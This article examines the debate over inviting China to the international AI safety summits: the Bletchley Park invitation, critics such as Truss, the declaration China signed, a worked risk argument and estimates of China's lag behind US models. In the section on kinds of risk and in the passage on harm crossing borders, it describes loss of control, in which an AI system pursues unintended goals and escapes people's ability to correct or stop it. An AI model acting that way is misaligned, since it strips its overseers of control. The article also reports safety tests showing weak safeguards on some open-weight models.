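# Inviting China to AI safety summits

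## What are the AI safety summits, and why is China's seat disputed?

Governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023. They have argued over whether China should attend since before the first one. China builds some of the world's most capable AI models, but many of the governments that most want such models to be safe also regard China as a threat to their security.

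Few other countries' absence would matter as much as China's, because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers, meaning that their companies and laboratories build models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including all four countries that have hosted a summit so far. Computing power is only a rough guide to who has the best models, but organisers in third countries have a similar view of who leads. *AI Sovereignty* (C4DT, 2026), the programme of a Swiss conference held before the next summit, describes AI capability as concentrating in these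 two countries while middle powers come to depend on systems they do not control.

### How the summits work

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit. Sunak (2023) argued in the *PM London Tech Week speech* that AI "doesn't respect traditional national borders", and he likened the planned meeting to COP, the annual UN climate conference. Unlike COP, which rests on a treaty with a permanent secretariat and has a place for every state that has joined the treaty, the AI summits have no treaty, members or secretariat. A different government hosts each time, sets the agenda and draws up the guest list. For example, Singapore's prime minister joined the leaders' session of the 2024 summit "at the invitation of" the South Korean president and the British prime minister, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Prime Minister Lawrence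 Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Place | Dates | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul, South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi, India | 16–20 February 2026 | India–AI Impact Summit |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit |

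The official name dropped the word "safety" after Bletchley, but the hosts treat the meetings as one series. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications counts Geneva as the fifth. The format has varied. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, as the UK government had announced in *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. No rule determines who hosts next. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, the Global Network Initiative complains that Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi meeting, and that the 2028 summit announced by the United Arab Emirates was still unconfirmed.

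The AI safety summits are at least partly invitation-only. The whole Bletchley summit was closed, with room for about 100 people, but later hosts added much larger events around the closed part. The Paris summit came at the end of a week of events, including a weekend on culture and AI that the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page advertised as open to the general public. In New Delhi, the programme included both a leaders' plenary and a trade fair, for which India's Press Information Bureau expected more than 150,000 visitors (*India-AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Governments still needed an invitation to the plenary, and the dispute over China is about this invitation-only part.

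The summits usually end with a non-binding declaration. The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) describes an initiative as "voluntary" in each of its seven thematic chapters. Governments negotiate one version of each text by consensus, without a vote, but a government that dislikes the result can decline to sign. The signatories to the Paris statement include China but not the United States or Britain (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

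### Why the guest list carries weight

No one can enforce a summit declaration, so much of its value depends on which governments sign it and what they heard from each other beforehand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three purposes for the summits: sharing evidence, giving governments an occasion to announce policies, and bringing national rules and company commitments into line. China's presence matters most for the third, because an absent government's rules stay out of line with the rest. Governments can publish reports on AI risks or announce domestic policies whether or not China attends. The United States, for example, issued a major executive order on AI just before Bletchley without needing anyone else's agreement.

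Other forums do not have to decide whether to invite China. All 193 member states of the United Nations may attend its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, so China has a right to attend. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and the OECD, a larger organisation of mostly rich democracies, also work on AI policy, but China belongs to neither. Diplomats call such groups "like-minded", meaning that their members share political values and often alliances, though in arguments about AI the term is usually a euphemism for a meeting without China.

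The summits fall between these models. They are small enough, in principle, for real negotiation, and the host is free to include a rival. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off for governments planning future meetings. Inviting every country gains legitimacy but risks weak results and a sprawling agenda. A select group can decide faster, but the countries left out will call it a rich countries' club. Letting the host choose is quick and flexible but leads to inconsistency from year to year and suspicions of favouritism.

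Their own proposal would remove much of that discretion. A core group would handle the governance of the most advanced AI, and countries would qualify by criteria such as national AI capability or legal authority over the companies that build leading systems. They name sixteen likely members by those criteria, including China. The memo's thirty authors include researchers at Chinese institutes and at Google DeepMind, so their preference for broad membership is unsurprising, but it is hard to see how any test of AI capability could exclude China. Governments have not adopted the proposal. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that hosts still set the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc. Each new host therefore has to decide largely afresh whether to invite China.

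In 2025, Velasco and colleagues recommended neutral venues because major AI powers are more likely to attend summits held there. Swiss officials seem to have had a similar idea. One told ThePrint that the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" fits Switzerland's neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

### Terms that recur in the debate

The first summit focused on "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The definition moves with the technology, so a model at the frontier in 2023 would be far behind it now. According to the same document, "AI safety" has no universally agreed definition, but the document uses it to mean preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental.

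An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first around the time of Bletchley, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it would give the public sector its own capacity for safety testing and research. Other governments followed, and in 2024 they formed a network. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its title as well, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its membership matters to the summits because they cover some of the same subjects.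 Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel shut out even with a seat at the summit itself.

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. In this debate the term mostly means American limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that these restrictions began in 2020 and that the Biden administration expanded them four times. The United States has therefore been trying to slow China's AI industry throughout the period in which other governments have been inviting China to discuss AI safety. Some people find that contradictory. Others compare it to the Cold War, when, as the paper notes, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental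 nuclear detonations while competing in almost everything else.

Official talks, which diplomats call "track one", take place between governments. Unofficial dialogues, or "track two", bring together people who do not speak for a government, such as scientists, former officials or company staff. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and Western countries have drafted joint statements about dangers that no developer should allow. Participants in an unofficial dialogue can speak more freely, but cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. The summits are official talks, although their hosts also invite companies and academics. The United States and China have also held official talks with each other outside the summits, so a country that misses a summit can still negotiate directly with a rival.

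### Three kinds of risk

People who argue about inviting China often have different dangers in mind, and the case for talking to a rival changes with the danger.

One risk is misuse by criminals or terrorists. The British introduction to the Bletchley summit gave the examples of a "bad actor" using AI to mount a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. A rival's cooperation might matter because an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, wherever it comes from.

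Another risk is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Bletchley had a separate discussion session on this, where delegates were to ask whether it could happen and what tools might give warning. The reason to involve a rival is that an uncontrolled system built in one country could do damage in every other, and neither side may want to slow down for safety if the other will not.

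Military use by states is different because the state itself intends to cause or threaten harm. Cooperation might matter here, as in arms control, because a government will seldom limit its own weapons unless its opponent does the same.

The summits have formally dealt with only part of this. Britain chose misuse and loss of control as the two themes for Bletchley, and by misuse it chiefly meant acts by groups and individuals rather than states. Military AI lies outside the series. A footnote in the draft Paris text, which the Council of the European Union circulated as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the scope to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Objections to discussing autonomous weapons with Beijing therefore don't apply to anything on the summits' agendas.

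Civilian safety and military capability overlap, however. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal gang, an intelligence service or the engineers trying to fix the flaws. A delegate who explains how to test for that ability is discussing civilian safety and, to some extent, military capability. Much of the worry about including China comes from this overlap.

### Four decisions in one invitation

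A summit host makes several decisions about China: whether to invite it at all, to which sessions, at what rank, and whether to seek its signature.

A country can be invited to a summit without being admitted to all of it, so the publicly debated decision, whether to invite, settles less than it seems to. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme for Bletchley, published two weeks beforehand, set aside the first day for a broad gathering with eight roundtables, on subjects from misuse to the duties of AI developers. On the second day, Sunak was to meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other ministers. Velasco and colleagues record that all the invited countries took part at ministerial level on the first day, and that a subset joined the leaders' session on the second and agreed a further statement on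 safety testing. A host can use such a programme to include a rival in the general discussion of risks but exclude it from allies' talks about how to test particular models.

The host decides whether to invite a president or a minister, but the guest government decides whom to send. Critics of engaging China object most to the prestige that a leader-level invitation confers, while supporters want an official senior enough to get a commitment acted on at home. Velasco and colleagues noted in 2025 that some countries sent heads of state to the summits while others sent lower-level officials, and warned that such differences can create tension and suggest uneven commitment.

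Seeking a rival's signature also has a drawback, because the text must then be one the rival can accept. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the first summit, is an example. In the text the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also allow that their approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which a democracy and a one-party state can both endorse without changing anything they do.

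Attending a summit and signing its declaration do not always go together. New Zealand was not among the countries at Bletchley but added its name to the declaration almost a year later. The same countries took part in Seoul as at Bletchley, according to Velasco and colleagues, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that China did not join the governments' statement there, although Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the separate safety pledges for companies. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts ten countries and the European Union behind the leaders' declaration and 27 countries and the European Union behind the ministers' statement.

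## How did Britain come to invite China to Bletchley Park, and who objected?

At first Britain looked likely to leave China out. In June 2023 the UK government, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised to bring together "key countries", technology companies and researchers. Sunak's remarks suggested that he mostly meant allies. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that he spoke of Britain's "commitment to an open, democratic international system" and of leading the way "together with our allies". Downing Street then said it would invite "like-minded" countries. Sunak repeated the phrase to the Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, and added that the world was "a long way" from an AI alliance that included countries such as China and Russia, according to The Independent's *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says*.

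Some of the early pressure to change course came from Sunak's own party. In June The Independent reported that senior Conservative MPs, including Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, wanted him to invite China. That same week, Sunak's technology adviser had warned that AI could be powerful enough to "kill many humans" within two years, which made it hard to justify discussing the danger only with allies.

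In July, a call to invite China also came from the Future of Britain Conference, run by the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank. Sir Patrick Vallance, who had recently stepped down as the government's chief scientific adviser, spoke there, and The National reported the story on 18 July in *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit*. A month later, an AI expert told the same newspaper that the summit's success depended largely on China attending. O'Callaghan (2023) noted in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance* that the government had still not announced a date or a guest list.

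The Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?* relayed press reports from mid-August in which an anonymous source described an internal debate among British officials over whether to invite China. Allies would probably object to sharing information about AI with Beijing, but excluding one of the two leading AI powers would be awkward because Britain wanted a multilateral summit. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which came out of a workshop of experts outside government, records that they also disagreed about inviting China, and suggests that smaller side meetings could limit the drawbacks of doing so.

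The summit's purpose was also becoming clearer. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping the government prepare it, told Bloomberg Radio that it was meant to be a platform where countries could jointly understand the risks of AI and consider how to reduce them. A rival fits more easily into such a meeting than into an alliance, which may explain the change of guest list better than lobbying does.

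### Which allied governments had reservations?

Japan's objection is the best documented. In August 2023 the newspaper Nikkei, citing Japanese and British government sources, reported that Japan had told Britain it would not support inviting China. According to Nikkei, Japan thought the G7 should reach some consensus of its own before China joined top-level discussions, and alternatives included a separate summit for G7 leaders. Japan had a stake in the G7 going first, because it had hosted the group's summit in May, when the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process to work out a common approach to generative AI.

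This account comes from *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that had reason to welcome a split in the G7. Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies, one of the scholars it interviewed, speculated that Tokyo wanted to be the only Asian voice in the discussion. Japan's objection itself is more credible, because Huw Roberts also named Japan among the invitation's detractors in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from RUSI, a British defence think tank. However, Roberts may have relied on the same Nikkei story, so the two accounts might not be independent.

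There is much less evidence that the United States and the European Union objected. According to the August press reports, "allies" were likely to oppose sharing AI information with China, but this was a prediction about unnamed governments, and a government could oppose sharing information and still be willing to attend a summit with a Chinese minister. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, both came to Bletchley. Japan also took part, on both days, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023).

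### The spying row and the confirmation

On 30 August James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit China in five years. Within weeks the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher said he was completely innocent.

The news gave Conservative critics of Sunak's China policy a new argument. HuffPost UK reported that some backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat", but Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge". Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told the Daily Mail that the summit should exclude China because it was not part of the "free world", and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak". He objected to engaging with China in general, so changing the summit's agenda would not have satisfied him.

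By mid-September there were also reports of a compromise in which Britain would invite Chinese officials but exclude them from half the summit. On 18 September China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) objected to that idea too, and blamed "anti-China forces" in London for undoing the goodwill of Cleverly's trip.

Cleverly confirmed the invitation the next day. He argued that Britain "cannot keep the UK public safe" from AI while excluding one of the countries that lead in it. He said the invitation fit Britain's existing policy on China, which was to protect British institutions and infrastructure, align with partners, and engage where that served the national interest. LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported that Sunak's representatives were still discussing with China and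 other countries what form their participation would take. Downing Street would not say whether the invitation went to President Xi Jinping and left it to Beijing to choose whom to send.

Reporters also asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as "like-minded". He did not claim that it did. He called China "an authoritarian country" and "a significant challenge", and said Britain would engage with it only when that was in the interest of the British public. The government had thus dropped its original test for the guest list without saying so explicitly.

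Prosecutors brought the criminal case behind the row in April 2024, charging Christopher Cash, the former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, with passing politically sensitive information to a Chinese intelligence agent. Both denied wrongdoing, and China called the case a fabrication, according to a Reuters explainer in the Malay Mail (2025). The Crown Prosecution Service dropped the charges on 15 September 2025, a month before the trial was due to start.

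The spying allegations that had strongly influenced the argument about Bletchley never reached a jury. The case collapsed partly over the word "threat", which Conservative backbenchers had also been fighting over. Because the charge came under the Official Secrets Act of 1911, prosecutors had to show that China was "an enemy", and they planned to do so by proving that it had been a current threat to national security between the end of 2021 and February 2023. Parkinson (2025), the director of public prosecutions, told four parliamentary committee chairs that the government's witness, a deputy national security adviser, would not say this in court. The adviser had pointed out that successive governments had declined to describe China that way. Opponents accused the Labour government that took office in 2024 of making the case fail to please Beijing. Dunton (2025) reported in *Probe into China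 spy trial collapse finds 'shambolic' processes in government* that a parliamentary inquiry found the handling of the case at times "shambolic", but found no evidence of a co-ordinated high-level effort to stop it.

### The ministers' case

Cleverly justified the invitation by arguing that if some of the most capable AI systems come from China, rules agreed without China would leave the British public exposed to those systems.

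Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave a slightly different reason in the week of the summit: countries might end up with incompatible ideas of what counts as safe. In an interview with City AM, *UK minister*, he rejected a world with "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and another method everywhere else. He also addressed the worry about giving away technology more directly than any other minister. He said the summit would discuss safety and "absolutely not" how to advance AI, which Britain would share only with allies. Safety and capability are harder to separate in practice than this assumes, but he at least told critics what the government thought it was protecting.

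Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, mostly defended the invitation by describing its limits. In September he called on governments to act together, telling the UN General Assembly that their task was to understand AI and "contain its risks". UN News covered the speech in *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. He was more guarded about China. On the morning of 26 October he told BBC radio that Beijing had accepted and that ministers expected its officials to come, but that "we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up". LBC reported the remarks in *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), a week before the summit opened.

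Later that morning Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) he spent only a few lines on the invitation to China. He acknowledged that some people thought he should have excluded China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. It "might not have been the easy thing to do", he added, "but it was the right thing to do". Because he argued only for trying to engage China, he could still have defended the attempt if China had stayed at home or refused to sign anything.

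### Truss's letter

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, published a letter the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed to learn" of it, although Cleverly had announced it five weeks earlier.

City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes Truss's letter at length. She objected on moral grounds to hosting a state that had "used and abused technology" to oppress millions of people. She argued that Beijing's attitude to AI was "fundamentally different" from the West's, because it saw the technology as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She also objected on practical grounds, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its record on international law. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, as Chatham House's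 *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted just before the meeting.

Truss backed this up with a precedent that was awkward for the government. In 2020, as digital secretary, Dowden had ordered the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Truss called that decision correct and thought it should have guided the invitation. The comparison has some force as a matter of consistency, since Dowden was now expecting Chinese officials at Bletchley Park. But Huawei's equipment would have been part of British infrastructure for years, while a summit delegate sees only what the host arranges. Camrose's reply about not sharing technology in effect addressed this point. Neither he nor Sunak had much of an answer to Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word. A later section assesses the strength of that objection.

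Some Chinese coverage would have confirmed the critics' fears about prestige. On 31 October, the Global Times article *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) presented the invitation as recognition of China's "indispensable role" in global cooperation on AI. But the commentators it quoted were not especially grateful and doubted that the summit would produce much.

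### 1 November: Wu Zhaohui and the opening session

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He was junior to many of the other guests, since the United States sent its vice-president and Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce. Wu's appearance on stage with Raimondo at the opening session was still symbolic, because her department had tightened its export controls on China just two weeks earlier. China's foreign ministry had responded by accusing the United States of violating the principles of a market economy.

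Wu's message was friendly. He said China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", and the delegation called for developing countries to have a larger part in governing AI, according to *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023) in Science and Technology Daily, the Chinese science ministry's newspaper. Two of Wu's other remarks were more pointed. He defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers but which some people in the West had begun to think dangerous. He also said all nations "have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took that as a reference to the chip restrictions and did not think the two countries were "coming together on AI from this summit", according to Henshall's *Why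 China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023).

Donelan called the mere attendance of Chinese officials a "massive" gesture. Elon Musk, who attended as the head of an AI company, praised Sunak for inviting China. "If they're not participants, it's pointless," he reportedly told journalists.

Chinese scientists went further than Wu did. On 26 October, the same day as Sunak's speech and Truss's letter, several Chinese academics joined Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, was among them. The paper was not a summit document and did not commit the Chinese government to anything. It surprised Drexel, because the Chinese authorities seldom welcome petitions, and Drexel suspected that the scientists had cleared it with officials beforehand. If they had, Drexel did not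 claim to know whether Beijing shared their concern or saw some other advantage in joining the discussion, such as buying time for its own developers.

### What China signed

Later that day the British government published the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both signed. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted the participating countries to use the phrase "catastrophic harm". The declaration included essentially that wording, and China agreed to it.

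The commitments that follow the warning are much weaker. The signatories agreed to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and to build a common scientific understanding of them. They also agreed to work on "building respective risk-based policies" (quoted in Wikiwand's *AI Safety Summit 2023*), where "respective" means that each government writes its own policy. The text sets no limits on what anyone may build, no deadlines and no inspections. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, wrote that the signatories had committed to working on "shared AI safety standards", which makes the agreement sound firmer than it is.

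ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* complained of a "clear lack of steps" towards regulation. Horsfall's opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat at the table*, called the invitation and the declaration together a clear sign of progress. Both descriptions are fair, because the declaration was the first international statement of its kind but required very little of its signatories.

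Sunak had proposed an expert panel to report on the state of AI science, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. By the end of the summit every country present, including China, had promised to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had agreed to chair the first report. Unlike most of the declaration, this was a promise outsiders could check, by seeing whether each government nominated someone.

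### 2 November: the half-hidden guest

The second day was for the smaller group. Sunak chaired what his government called a meeting of "like-minded senior representatives", a phrase from June that had then described the whole summit. China did not appear on the British list of participants. Wu was missing from the official handshakes and from that day's group photograph of leaders, and journalists concluded that Britain had shut China out.

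On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had in fact attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, according to *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (Kontan), a Reuters report that the Indonesian newspaper carried that day. Asked why Wu had not featured in the public events, the ministry referred the question to the British. A British spokesperson would not comment on any individual country's participation.

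It is not entirely clear which meeting Wu attended. Reuters treated it as the one Sunak chaired. But the programme published in October also had Donelan meeting ministers separately on the second day, and a vice-minister would have fitted in more naturally there. The Chinese statement is compatible with either. If Wu was in Sunak's meeting, the two-day format's separation of the broad gathering from the allies' session was partly for show.

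The only explanation for the secrecy from a British minister came from Dowden, who had told Bloomberg TV on the first day that Britain and its allies would hold some sessions among themselves, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters raised two other possibilities, that Britain wanted to show a united front around an agreement China did not support, and that diplomatic protocol kept Wu out of view because the other participants were more senior. Protocol could explain Wu's absence from a photograph, but not why Britain declined even to confirm that Wu was in the building. The criticism at home is a more likely reason for that, though no official said so.

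The agreement was a non-binding plan to work together on testing new AI models for safety, including before release. Eleven of the participants, counting the EU as one and including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, joined it along with eight leading AI companies. China did not. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the proposal, which implies that Beijing had the opportunity. But Sunak described the deal as one among "like-minded governments", which suggests that it was never meant for China. The public record does not show whether China turned the plan down or was never asked. A refusal would support those who thought that China would sign only empty texts, but if nobody asked, its absence is not evidence of whether it was willing.

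### Were both sets of doubters wrong?

In his speech closing the summit, Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others had said he could never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak, 2023).

Events support him against the second group, at least if "an agreement" means the declaration. China came, signed a text that warned of catastrophic harm, and agreed to nominate experts for the scientific report. Anyone who had predicted that the United States and China could not sign the same statement on AI risk was wrong. But China was not part of the agreement that asked governments to work with actual models, so doubters who meant that kind of cooperation had not yet been proved wrong.

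Sunak had a much weaker case against the first group, because neither Truss nor Duncan Smith had claimed that China would refuse to sign. Truss had predicted that China would sign the declaration and then ignore it, which nobody could test in two days. At the closing news conference, a reporter asked why people should trust China to comply. Sunak called that a glass-half-empty view and pointed out that China had turned up and signed the declaration. That did not answer the question, which would also be hard to answer later because the declaration contained little that a government could visibly break. Duncan Smith had objected that engagement with Beijing looks weak, and China's signature could not refute that judgement about Britain's standing.

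Sunak could fairly claim that inviting China had not ruined the summit. The feared walkout by allies did not happen, even though Japan had reportedly opposed the invitation, and the like-minded governments still reached their own agreement on testing the next day. Britain had to divide the programme and be somewhat evasive about the guest list to achieve both.

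## Why would AI safety depend on including the leading AI powers?

Sunak had argued that a serious AI strategy must at least try to engage every leading AI power. Written out in full, the argument behind that has four premises:

1. Some of the harm that advanced AI could do would cross borders.
2. A country with developers near the frontier could cause that harm alone, however careful everyone else was.
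3. Outside pressure, such as export controls, would delay that country without stopping it.
4. Talks could change how that country behaves.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the harm stayed within borders, each government could address it by regulating its own developers. If export controls could keep China from building a dangerous model, nobody would need China's agreement. If talks never changed what China did, inviting it would achieve little, even if the danger were real.

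One of the earliest clear versions of this argument came from a workshop that GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, held before the Bletchley summit. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim, who wrote it up, expected global governance of AI to fail if it never included China, which they called the world's third major AI power. They argued that irresponsible Chinese policies could threaten every other state's security, and that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would "probably only delay" China's ability to build high-risk models. One attendee disagreed, thinking Chinese officials would make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim accepted that an invitation would have drawbacks. For example, other governments might be less keen to come, and people might avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room.

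Horsfall made the same argument after the summit, but conceded that Truss might well be right that China would not keep its word. Those two views are consistent only if talks can do some good even when China doesn't fully comply, perhaps by changing what Chinese officials believe about the risks.

### Can harm from one country's models reach the others?

The evidence is strongest for misuse. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI that could cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

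Something similar may have happened in South Korea that autumn, when an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cited public accounts that the attacker had used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An attack like this requires only a capable model that anyone can get, not a decision by the Chinese government.

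Many of China's best models are open-weight, which makes this problem harder to fix. A company can repair a weakness in a model it keeps on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, as The Next Web points out in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The committee chairs say that removing a model's safeguards can cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

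The safeguards may not be strong to begin with. In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, which had signed the safety pledges in Seoul. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models' safeguards did in the comparison.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a controlled test of a later Zhipu model, GLM 5.3. The model wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox's users. More than 200 million people use the browser, and most of them live in countries with no say over what Zhipu releases.

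The argument about loss of control rests more on reasoning than on incidents. A system that escaped its developers' control could presumably act anywhere over the internet.

### What is one country's care worth?

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that two countries each have one developer, and that each developer has a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident if it is careless and a 1% chance if it is careful. If both are careless, the chance that neither causes an accident in a given year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one accident is 19%.

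Suppose two countries each have one AI developer, and an accident at either would harm both countries. Each year, a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing an accident and a careful one has a 1% chance. If both are careless, the annual risk to each country is 19%. If only the first country's developer is careful, the risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9), or 10.9%. That country has cut the risk from its own developer by nine-tenths, but its total risk by less than half. If both are careful, the total is about 2%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is about 88% if both are careless, 68% if one is careful and 18% if both are.

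Now suppose the second developer is far behind. Its models are weaker, so its risk is only 1% if it is careless and 0.1% if it is careful.

| Yearly chance of at least one accident | Second developer level with the first | Second developer far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both careless | 19% | 10.9% |
| Only the first careful | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Both careful | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If the first developer is already careful, persuading the second to be careful too reduces risk by 8.9 percentage points when the two are level, but by only 0.9 points when the second is far behind.

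If an invitation to a summit had even a one-in-twenty chance of making anyone careful, it would remove about 0.45 points of risk a year on average if China is level with the frontier, which might justify considerable diplomatic awkwardness. If China is behind, it would remove less than 0.05 points. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how close China is to the frontier.

### How far behind is China?

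Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that, by this measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Figures from 2026 are mostly at the lower end of that range. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is only an indirect measure of China's position, because some open-weight models are American or European and some Chinese models are closed. Still, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber abilities.

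The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, giving models 70 cybersecurity tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before. Allowing for uncertainty, the institute put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Two governments have now reached similar estimates, and neither has a reason to overstate China's progress.

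The House committee chairs conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in fields such as cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect.

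Some widely quoted figures make the gap between American and Chinese AI sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

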